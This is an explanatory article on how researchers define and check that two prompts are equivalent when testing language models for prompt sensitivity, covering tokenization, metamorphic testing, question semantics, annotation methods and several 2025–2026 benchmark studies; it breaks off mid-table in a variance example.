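# When do two prompts count as the same? Definitions of semantic equivalence in testing language models

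## Why a rewording test needs a definition of equivalence

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. The prompt includes the instructions, any worked examples, the question and the layout. People who test these models often give a model two versions of the same question and check whether the response changes. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's responses change across prompts that the testers take to be equivalent. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that small edits to the prompts lowered average accuracy by up to about 21%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between layouts.

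The results of a rewording test depend on the researchers' judgement, before they run the model, that two versions of a prompt ask the same thing. Researchers make that judgement in different ways, which conflict even on ordinary examples. This is partly because a prompt takes several forms as a model processes it, and two prompts can match in one form but differ in the next.

### From text to probabilities

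A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has an ID number, which the model uses to look up the list of numbers that its computation starts with. Tokenizers differ in where they cut. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which may be one token or may be split into "dog" and "s", in which case the model has to combine the two.

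Typos that a human reader hardly notices can greatly change how a tokenizer splits a word. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the word "development" is a single token. Swapping two letters to get "develpoment" produces four tokens, "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Inserting an "f" instead produces "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment".

The lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the steps. Each layer computes a new list for every token, using only that token's current list and those of the tokens to its left. Each new list is called a hidden state. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire prompt, because every other token has tokens to its right. The model uses this hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next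 token.

Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, also responds to surface details. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that changing only the letter case shifts attention. It finds the same direction of shift in Gemma-2, which can represent "RUNNING" as one token, and in models that split the word into several, so the effect does not come only from how the tokenizer splits words.

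To write a whole response, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. The probability of a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

A prompt's output distribution gives the probability of every possible response. A tester sees only one response, a sample of responses, or the probabilities of a few candidate answers. If the software draws each token at random according to its probability, the same prompt can yield different responses on two runs, so a single changed response is weak evidence that the distribution has changed.

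### Benchmarks, gold answers and perturbations

A benchmark is a collection of test items, each with a gold answer, the answer recorded as correct. In one *TokSuite* item, the model has to complete "The capital of France is". The gold answer is Paris, and the wrong options are London, Berlin and Rome. Altıntaş and colleagues score such an item by comparing the probabilities of the four completions, adjusted for length. Other testers have the model write the letter of the option it chooses. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold answer.

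A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to a prompt while trying to leave its meaning intact. The main kinds are these:

- Typos and other damage to words, such as missing letters, stray spaces, or two words run together. *TokSuite* includes slips that come from real keyboards: people typing Turkish on an English keyboard produce "s" for "ş".
- Padding, which puts meaningless characters around the prompt. Romanou and colleagues add five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end.
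- Rewording, anywhere from one synonym to a free paraphrase. Testers often have a second language model write the paraphrases.
- Changes of layout, for instance in the order of the answer options, the separators between parts of the prompt, or the use of capitals.
- Added context, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional sentence, or an explanation of the question.

These changes differ a lot in how likely they are to alter the question. Padding leaves every word in place. Added context introduces new words, so a tester has to argue that they make no difference. Typos are usually harmless, but occasionally one produces another English word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", 6 of their 14 models, which differed only in their tokenizers, got the answer wrong.

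Whether those six models made a mistake depends on the standard of equivalence. A person would repair the typo without thinking and say seven, and by that standard the models were wrong. Read literally, though, the new prompt has no correct answer, so no response to it could be an error.

### What a changed response proves

A rewording test is a form of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for testing programs without a test oracle, meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for language models the correct output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs the program on a source input and on a follow-up input derived from it, then checks that the two outputs are related as expected. Terragni (2026), in *From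 Untestable to Testable*, uses squaring as an example, since negating a number must leave its square unchanged, whatever the square is.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule as an implication. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a program $f$,

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

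where $\mathcal{R}_i$ is a relation between the inputs and $\mathcal{R}_o$ a relation between the outputs. In a rewording test, $\mathcal{R}_i$ says that the two prompts are equivalent and $\mathcal{R}_o$ says that the two responses agree. The model fails only if the left side is true and the right side false. If the prompts were not equivalent, a changed response is no evidence against the model, and it may well be what a good model should produce.

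People can disagree about whether two sentences are equivalent, whereas nobody disputes it for numbers. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three models, using 36 relations, most of which required the answer to stay the same. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers read more than 900 of these failures and judged about 62% to be real faults. They drew equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% does not carry over directly to all the failures. False alarms came most often from edits that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?".

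Repeating a test does not filter out false alarms caused by bad edits, where the two prompts were never equivalent. Cho and colleagues ran failing tests ten times in all and found that 46% of these false alarms recurred in every run, compared with 21% of real faults. A bad edit is still there on every run, so a tester who keeps only the most repeatable failures will tend to keep the non-equivalent pairs.

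A passing test also proves less than it seems to, because a model can be consistently wrong. In roughly 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the first answer was wrong.

Equivalence also depends on the task. Cho and colleagues treat "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" as the same question. But if a model is scoring how positive a review is, changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may rightly raise the score. If the model only has to label the review positive, neutral or negative, the same change should not affect the label.

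Cho and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and edited only the text they applied to. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*. In one experiment, the model had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The two sentences stayed the same while the instructions directed attention to support, to contradiction or to missing information. Kim and colleagues argue that such wording changes how the model interprets the task, so a different label does not necessarily indicate instability. Their instructions differ by design, and much more than "tallest" differs from "highest", so the argument does not excuse errors that a model makes when padding is added. It does apply to many paraphrased instructions, but it is hard to say exactly where it stops applying.

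### Four candidate definitions

A definition of equivalence specifies what must match between two prompts. This can be a fact about the task and the person asking, or a fact about the model. In either case, it can concern the answers or something that underlies them, so there are four candidates.

| | Concerns answers | Concerns something behind the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Task and asker** | Gold-answer equivalence: the prompts have the same correct answer, and both contain what a solver needs to reach it | Intent equivalence: the prompts express the same intent, meaning what the person writing wants to get from the model |
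| **Model** | Output equivalence: the prompts produce the same output distribution | Representational equivalence: the prompts produce the same internal states in the respects that matter |

The definitions in the top row don't depend on the model, since two prompts that have the same gold answer or express the same intent do so whichever model receives them. The definitions in the bottom row always apply to a particular model, because one model may treat two prompts alike where another does not. The rows also differ in how they can be used in a test. If equivalence is defined as "same outputs", every model will pass a test of whether equivalent prompts get the same outputs.

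The terms "behavioural" and "internal" are each ambiguous between cells of the table. Romanou and colleagues call their definition of equivalence behavioural, but their criterion is that the expected gold answer stays the same. That belongs in the top left cell, though a reader could easily place it in the bottom left, which covers what the model was observed to do. "Internal" can describe either an intent in the asker's mind or a hidden state in the model, which have little to do with each other. A contrast between behavioural and internal equivalence could therefore mean any of four contrasts.

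Identical final states give identical next-token probabilities, but the bottom row needs more than one cell because two prompts can also produce the same output through different internal states. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied how groups of input variables combine to produce a model's response. They found that a slight change to the prompt can greatly disrupt these combinations while the output stays the same.

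The phrase "in the respects that matter" is vague, but the definition needs it. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) show why with a limiting case in which the text does not change at all. They override the tokenizer and split the same string in different places, so that "probable", for example, enters the model as "prob" and "able". They did this to programming problems at different stages in the training of one model, OLMo-2-7B. As training went on, the average shift in the last token's hidden state shrank in every layer they examined except the final one, where it grew, but it never disappeared. Some problems were solved only with the unusual splits. A definition that required identical hidden states would therefore count the same text, split in two ways, as two different prompts.

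The distances between differently worded prompts are even larger, at least in raw terms. Liu and Chu compared how Llama3.2-3B processes templates with the same meaning and found that the distance between hidden states rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Hidden states generally get larger from layer to layer, so some of that rise may reflect their size rather than a growing difference in how the model handles the two prompts.

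### Four pairs of prompts

The definitions come apart on particular pairs, and four are enough to show most of it.

- Pair (a): "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?"
- Pair (b): "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?"
- Pair (c): one multiple-choice question with its options in two orders. The question is "What is the capital of France?", first with the options A. Paris, B. London, C. Berlin, D. Rome, and then with A. Rome, B. Berlin, C. London, D. Paris.
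- Pair (d): "What is the quickest way to Terminal B?" and "How do I get to the gate for flight 718?"

Pair (a) is the kind of rewording that testers have in mind when they call two prompts equivalent. In pair (b), the correct answer to both questions is Paris, but the questions are about different facts, and a person could easily know only one of them. Pair (c) keeps every word but changes the correct letter from A to D, so the correct answer changes only if the answer is taken to be the letter rather than the city.

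Pair (d) has no recorded gold answer. Suppose flight 718 leaves from Terminal B. A passenger on that flight might type either prompt and want the same directions, while somebody meeting a friend at Terminal B would type only the first. If the airline then moves the flight to another terminal, the two prompts call for different directions, even though their wording has not changed.

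## How people judge that two prompts ask the same thing

In their handbook chapter *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish three meanings of the word "question": the interrogative sentence, the act of asking, and the content, which is what somebody asks. The prompts in pair (a), "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", are different sentences. The act can differ too, since a tourist asks to find out and an examiner asks to test a pupil. Readers who call the two prompts the same question mean that the content is the same. A person can also ask the same thing without an interrogative sentence, as in "Please tell me what the capital of France is".

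Almost everyone would judge pair (a) without hesitation. For harder pairs, it helps to define the content of a question. Formal semantics, which describes meaning mathematically, offers several definitions.

### The same answer in every circumstance

Semanticists usually explain the meaning of a statement by the circumstances in which it would be true. Questions are neither true nor false, so Hamblin (1973), in *Questions in Montague English*, explained them through their answers. On his account, "Who walks?" stands for a set of propositions: that Mary walks, that John walks, and so on for every individual. Asking the question sets up a choice among these propositions, and two questions are the same if they stand for the same set.

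It is hard to decide which answers belong in the set. If someone asks "Who is coming for dinner tonight?", the reply might be "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" or "I don't know". Of these replies, Hamblin's theory includes only "Paul is coming". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* points out that it is unclear why the theory excludes the rest.

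In 1984 Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed using only the complete true answer. If Paul and Nina are coming and nobody else is, the complete answer is that only Paul and Nina are coming. Every possible circumstance $w$ then has one complete answer, $Q(w)$. Putting together the circumstances that share an answer divides all the possibilities into cells that don't overlap, which mathematicians call a partition. Two questions are the same if they produce the same partition:

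$$Q_1 \equiv Q_2 \iff Q_1(w) = Q_2(w) \text{ for every possible circumstance } w$$

Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon but the Louvre stayed in Paris. The answer to both prompts in pair (a) would then be Lyon. In pair (b), the answer to "What is the capital of France?" would be Lyon, but the answer to "Which city is home to the Louvre?" would still be Paris. The prompts in pair (b) are therefore different questions, even though the answer to both is Paris today.

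Yes-or-no questions, which are common in benchmarks, are a problem for the definition that counts two questions as the same when they divide the possibilities in the same way. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" and "Did the meeting lack a quorum?" are the same question under this definition, but "yes" to one means "no" to the other. A tester who compares the literal responses will see a change even when both responses report the same fact.

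The definition also has trouble with arithmetic, because it treats "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 9 + 2?" as the same question. The answers, 56 and 11, are each correct in every possible circumstance, so each question puts all the possibilities into a single cell. Anyone testing models on mathematics can avoid this problem by letting the numbers vary and counting two versions of a word problem as equivalent if they would have the same answer whatever numbers went into the matching places.

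Some questions have no clear complete answer, such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" when Ann stays at home. In inquisitive semantics, a later approach, any information that settles the issue is an answer. The choice of theory makes little difference for the short factual questions in most rewording tests. Under all of these theories, two questions must share more than their answer in the actual world to count as the same.

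### Paraphrase comes in degrees

Everyday paraphrase is a looser standard. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that have the same meaning but may differ in words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words but still qualify. Other pairs are paraphrases only in some contexts. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" unless the speaker belongs to a sports club. "My chihuahua is sick" implies "My dog is sick", but the reverse holds only for a listener who knows which dog it is. Wahle objects to the usual yes-or-no label for paraphrases because it doesn't show which linguistic changes preserve the meaning.

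Formal sameness is also transitive, meaning that if A is the same question as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. But two rewordings can each be close to the original without being close to each other. Test sets often contain seven or eight rewordings of one question, so it matters whether anyone compared the rewordings with each other or only with the original.

Sometimes a pair of prompts meets one standard but not the other, even when researchers offer it as a clear case. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) study prompts that tell a language model to grade other models' responses. One prompt asks "Is the response understandable?" and a variant asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They hold that the two have the same propositional content and differ only in emphasis, with "clear and easy" suggesting a stricter requirement.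 But for a response that can be understood only with effort, the correct answer is yes to the original and no to the variant. The prompts therefore ask different things under the formal definition, though most people would still accept them as paraphrases.

### Four ways to certify a pair

Nobody can check every possible circumstance, so researchers rely on substitutes, the most direct of which is asking people. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge, yes or no, whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". Subasic and colleagues had annotators rate the degree to which two prompts required the same evaluation task. Romanou and colleagues ran an annotation study for their own criterion, that the gold answer stays the same.

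Annotators overlook differences that show up only in circumstances they don't think of. They can also call two instructions equivalent and then follow them differently. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewording the annotation guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. These figures are values of kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

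$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Another method is to test for entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Faghih and colleagues used a classifier that estimates entailment, and kept a rewording only if it scored above 0.75 in both directions. Requiring both is good at catching rewordings that drop or add a condition. For example, "It is a chihuahua" entails "It is a dog", but not the reverse. However, such classifiers learn mostly from statements, and entailment between questions is a different relation. One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second, as "Who is coming to the party?" entails "Is John coming?". A score learned from statements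 may not track this relation.

Measuring embedding similarity takes less effort. An encoder model turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the tester measures how close the two lists are. Texts that share a topic and most of their words tend to come out close, including some whose meanings differ. Removing "not" from Wahle's example, "Do not postpone what you seek to do", reverses its meaning. Changing a number can cause the same problem. "Ann has 12 apples and eats 3. How many are left?" has a different answer if she eats 4, but the two versions differ by only one digit and can easily pass a similarity threshold.

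The judge prompts that Subasic and colleagues tested had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, well above a commonly used threshold of 0.80. Similarity did not predict whether two prompts would lead to the same grades (r = −0.11, p = 0.157). This is limited evidence against embeddings, because nearly all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. The embeddings also came from a separate encoder, so they don't show how the model under test represents the prompts in its hidden states.

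Finally, a tester can ask a language model to judge. Faghih and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to answer in one word whether a rewording had the same intent, meaning and assumptions as the original. A capable model should notice a missing "not" or a changed number. But GPT-4.1-mini had also written the rewordings, so if it misread a question when rewording it, it may have misread it the same way when checking.

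In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) rewrote 15 prompts in nine styles, such as polite, aggressive or full of jargon, and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each rewrite kept the original meaning. The average ratings ranged from 4.28 to 5.00 out of 5. GPT-4.1 then answered the prompts and rated how similar its responses were, with averages from 3.11 to 3.67. Sotic and Kamps call validating equivalence an open challenge and warn that using one model to both answer and judge may introduce bias. Prompts rewritten to request step-by-step reasoning averaged 4.78 for equivalence, although they asked for reasoning as well as an answer.

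### Three studies from 2026

For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues took 2,781 questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". The researchers discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then applied the language-model judge and the entailment filter, both of which compared each rewording only with the original. Thirteen models answered every version, with random sampling switched off.

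Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, and never by more than 7.3, but results on individual questions were much less stable. Each answer was graded correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted. On up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B reached that level on TruthfulQA, yet its majority-vote accuracy did not change because the questions it gained and lost cancelled out. For some models, more than 47% of the sets of wordings contained at least two different grades. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the same two measures were only 3.1% and 15.1%.

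Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs. Their verdicts matched the pipeline's on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA.

The same team then widened the test to six benchmarks and more than twenty models. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, define the accessibility $A_q$ of a question $q$ as the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen equivalent wording. From this they derive the chance that at least one of five wordings succeeds and the chance that all five do, averaged over questions:

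$$\text{Access@5} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[1-(1-A_q)^5\right], \qquad \text{Reliable@5} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[A_q^5\right]$$

A model that answers half the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none averages 50% and scores 50% on both Access@5 and Reliable@5. A model with a 50% chance of answering each wording of every question correctly also averages 50%, but it scores about 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

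Such reversals are common among real models. In 118 comparisons between models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders 53% of the time. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B beat LLaMA-3.1 8B by 10.0 points on Reliable@5 but trailed it by 9.3 on Access@5. Most of the reversals were small, though. Both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 of the comparisons. Some reversal also follows from the way the measures are calculated. With two wordings instead of five, the two measures always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other.

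Faghih and colleagues also checked whether the variation came only from random sampling. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks, each in seven wordings and five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats. Random sampling therefore can't explain all of the variation, but some of it could still come from rewordings that changed the question, since those would also produce more disagreement than repeats.

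In this study, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged the rewordings, so the model that wrote them no longer checked them. The human check covers 1,072 pairs, with agreement of 96.9% on SimpleQA, 97.7% on GSM8K and 98.0% on TruthfulQA. The number of pairs per benchmark and two of the three percentages are the same as in the earlier study, so this is probably largely the same annotation and not an independent check.

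Unlike Faghih and colleagues, who reworded questions, Subasic and colleagues reworded instructions. They took established prompts for grading responses, had Claude 3 Opus write four variants of each, and ran five models as graders on 12 datasets. When a model graded the same material five times with one prompt, its grades agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the reworded prompts, kappa averaged 0.40 over models and types of grading, and the paper's headline figure is 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The result also counts against using a language model to certify that two prompts are equivalent, because that is a grading task too and the verdict may depend on how the tester words the request.

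Three annotators rated the equivalence of each pair of prompts, including pairs of variants, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81).

### Agreement with whom?

The 92 to 98% from Faghih and colleagues and the 0.78 from Subasic and colleagues measure different things. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, each pair received one yes or no from one annotator, and the percentage is the share of pairs on which that answer matched the pipeline's. Faghih and colleagues say that this is not agreement between annotators, and it would not show how often two people disagree about the same pairs.

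The percentage also doesn't correct for chance agreement. The annotators were checking rewordings that the pipeline had kept, so an annotator who pressed "yes" every time without reading would have agreed with it 100% of the time. Because the pipeline's label never varies, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is zero, however high the percentage. The figures are better read as acceptance rates. Annotators rejected about 2 to 3% of the pairs in the later study and 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs in the earlier one.

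The annotators in the *Prompt Lottery* study agreed with each other, and their ratings averaged 76 out of 100. Alpha, the measure of their agreement, can be high only if ratings differ from pair to pair and the annotators see the same differences, so the shortfall from 100 is unlikely to be just noise. Some pairs were probably less equivalent than others, and the annotators could tell which. Repeating the analysis on only the highest-rated pairs would show how much of the graders' instability comes from the lower-rated pairs.

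### What a few bad pairs do to the results

An error rate of 3% sounds harmless, but rewording tests count changed answers, and bad pairs produce a lot of those. Suppose 3% of pairs are not really equivalent and the model's answer changes on 80% of them, while on the genuine pairs it changes 5% of the time. The share of all pairs that show a change is

$$0.03 \times 0.80 + 0.97 \times 0.05 = 0.024 + 0.0485 = 0.0725$$

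The tester reports that 7.25% of answers changed. Bad pairs account for 0.024 of the 0.0725, or a third of the changes. The proportion depends heavily on how stable the model is:

| Change rate on genuine pairs | Reported change rate | Share of changes from bad pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.8% | 11% |
| 5% | 7.25% | 33% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 71% |

A test set that is good enough for a weak model can therefore be misleading for a strong one. Some evidence of this comes from Faghih and colleagues' first study, which repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter that kept a rewording only if GPT-5 also accepted it. The share of questions on which the original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. It fell only from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B, and rose slightly for Qwen-3 0.6B. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings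 do not depend on the strictness of the filter. That holds for the overall pattern, but between a third and a half of the measured instability disappeared for the two GPT-4.1 models. Bad pairs need not explain the whole drop, because some of the rewordings that GPT-5 rejected may have been sound but difficult.

Bad rewordings have a greater effect on measures that look for any disagreement within a set. If 3% of rewordings are bad and the errors are independent, a set of eight has a 22% chance of containing at least one. At the 7.6% rejection rate for GSM8K, the chance is 47%. Errors probably cluster on questions that are hard to reword, which would lower both figures. A single bad rewording usually doesn't change a majority vote across the set, but it can cause a failure under a rule that all versions must succeed.

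In the example with a 5% change rate, only 7.25% of the pairs showed a change, and these include every false alarm. Two annotators could remove most of the false alarms by reading only those pairs, without seeing the model's responses. Comparing their judgments would also show how often people agree on the pairs that determine the result.

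## Equivalence by the correct answer

Comparing what two questions mean is hard, so some researchers compare only their correct answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as semantics-preserving if it leaves the gold answer unchanged and removes no information needed to answer the question. They accept small changes in style or formality.

This definition ignores how a model processes the two versions. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may split the edited question into completely different tokens, and that further differences can appear deeper in the model. They set these differences aside because they are irrelevant to a user, who expects the same output either way. They grant that their definition, like an earlier sensitivity index called POSIX, relies to some extent on what the user intends. But they tie it to the gold answer, so an annotator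 only has to decide whether that answer is still correct for the edited question.

### Earlier tests that kept the label

The idea is older than chatbots. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for rewordings that made a model change its prediction. For an original $x$, a rewording $x'$ and a model $f$, they wrote the target as two separate conditions:

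$$\text{SemEq}(x, x') \;\wedge\; f(x) \neq f(x')$$

Because the conditions are separate, a tester can't infer from the model's response whether the pair was equivalent. In one experiment, at least ten crowd workers rated each pair from 1 to 5, and a pair counted as equivalent if the median rating was 4 or more. One rule the search found was to double the question mark, which led a question-answering model into mistakes on about 3% of examples. The model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but changed its answer to "more than 1,050,000" when the question ended in "??".

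Two years later, in *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced invariance tests, in which an edit no longer has to preserve the meaning, only the label. For example, they took a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba and changed "Cuba" to "Canada". The tweet now asks for something else, but it is just as positive, so a program that labels sentiment should give the same label. One commercial program changed its prediction on 20.8% of such tests. Like other metamorphic tests, these work on unlabelled text.

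The Brittlebench definition also depends on the task. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" gives an equivalent prompt if the task is to label the sentiment, but not if it is to identify where the customer wants to fly.

### The Brittlebench experiment

Romanou and colleagues used 15 perturbations in four groups. Six damage words or spacing: typos, deleted stopwords (short words such as "of" and "to"), merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces. Three pad the prompt, three add context, and three use GPT-4o to paraphrase it by changing the vocabulary, changing the syntax, or rewording freely. Some default settings alter the prompt heavily. For example, the typo tool works with a 50% probability for each word and a 50% probability for each character.

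Eight models answered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MathQA (mathematics word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning). Two were commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six were Llama and Qwen models with downloadable weights. Each model was instructed to put the letter of its answer inside a tag, and the scoring software read only that letter.

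To check that the gold answers were still correct, the researchers focused on the four riskiest edits: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. Three experts labelled 35 pairs for each combination of benchmark and edit, judging whether the edit had changed or removed crucial information. GPT-5, using more reasoning than when it was the model being tested, judged 100 pairs per combination, or 2,400 in all, and found five failures. In such failures, the edit affected a word that the question's logic depended on, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting the "of" that related two quantities. Three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

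Five failures in 2,400 is a preservation rate of 99.8%, but that is the judge's figure. Romanou and colleagues don't give the share of pairs that the experts rejected, and their agreement statistics suggest that it was higher. The experts' labels matched the judge's on 94.0% of pairs. A judge that accepts nearly everything can disagree with people only where they reject a pair, which would put the experts' rejections at around 6%. The experts' agreement with each other points to an even higher rate. They agreed on 89.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.714, which implies a chance agreement of

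$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.892 - 0.714}{1 - 0.714} \approx 0.62$$

Two people who answer only yes or no would reach that level of agreement by chance if each rejected about a quarter of the pairs. The two estimates are inconsistent, so the experts' sample may have included some deliberately bad pairs, as the sample for the paraphrase ratings did, or the statistics may also cover the type of error. Even 6% would matter, because a model that normally scores 75% would lose about 3 points if it could only guess among four options on those questions.

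### Accuracy and rankings

The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging perturbation in each group. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Words and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
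| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

Damage to words and spacing lowered every model's score by a similar amount, regardless of model size. Paraphrases made little difference except to GPT-5, which did worse, and both Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on them. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The comparison is biased against the first column because each figure is the worst result in its group, and that column's group has six perturbations instead of three.

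The headline loss of about 21% comes from one small model and one edit. With five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, it fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. A model that had lost track of the question should still get about 25% by guessing on four-option questions, so many of its responses probably contained no letter that the software could read. Gold-answer scoring does not distinguish a missing letter from a wrong one.

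Losses were far larger on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Word-level damage cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen 32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damage into their programs, writing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which can't run. It is doubtful that these edits meet the definition, because a HumanEval prompt is partly code, in which a space inside a name matters, and the 2,400 judged pairs came only from the multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, where the answer is a number, padding lowered Qwen 32B's score by 44.6 points, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's by 11.8.

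Perturbations also changed how the models ranked against each other. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six models with downloadable weights on each task before and after each perturbation, and the order changed in 63% of cases, counting even a swap between two neighbours. Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, measures how large the changes were. In prompts without worked examples, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks. A single swap of neighbours among six models gives 0.94, so on average the punctuation edit changed the order only slightly more than that, while the line breaks changed it much more. Some swaps would also happen if the researchers ran the same prompts again, and the 63% figure is not adjusted for that.

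### How much of the variance comes from wording

An average loss doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time. To find out, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the scores into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording. They followed Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which split the variance between questions and repeated answers to the same question.

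Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 if not. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings under which it gets item $i$ right, and $\bar p$ its accuracy over everything. Each score's distance from the overall accuracy has two parts:

$$Y_{ij} - \bar p = (Y_{ij} - p_i) + (p_i - \bar p)$$

Now square both sides and average over all items and wordings. The cross term disappears, because within each item the differences $Y_{ij} - p_i$ add up to zero. Scores of 0 and 1 with mean $p_i$ have variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, so for $n$ items

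$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}_{\text{items}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{wording}}$$

Suppose a model answers four items under four wordings each:

| Item | Scores | $p_i$ | $p_i(1-p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |
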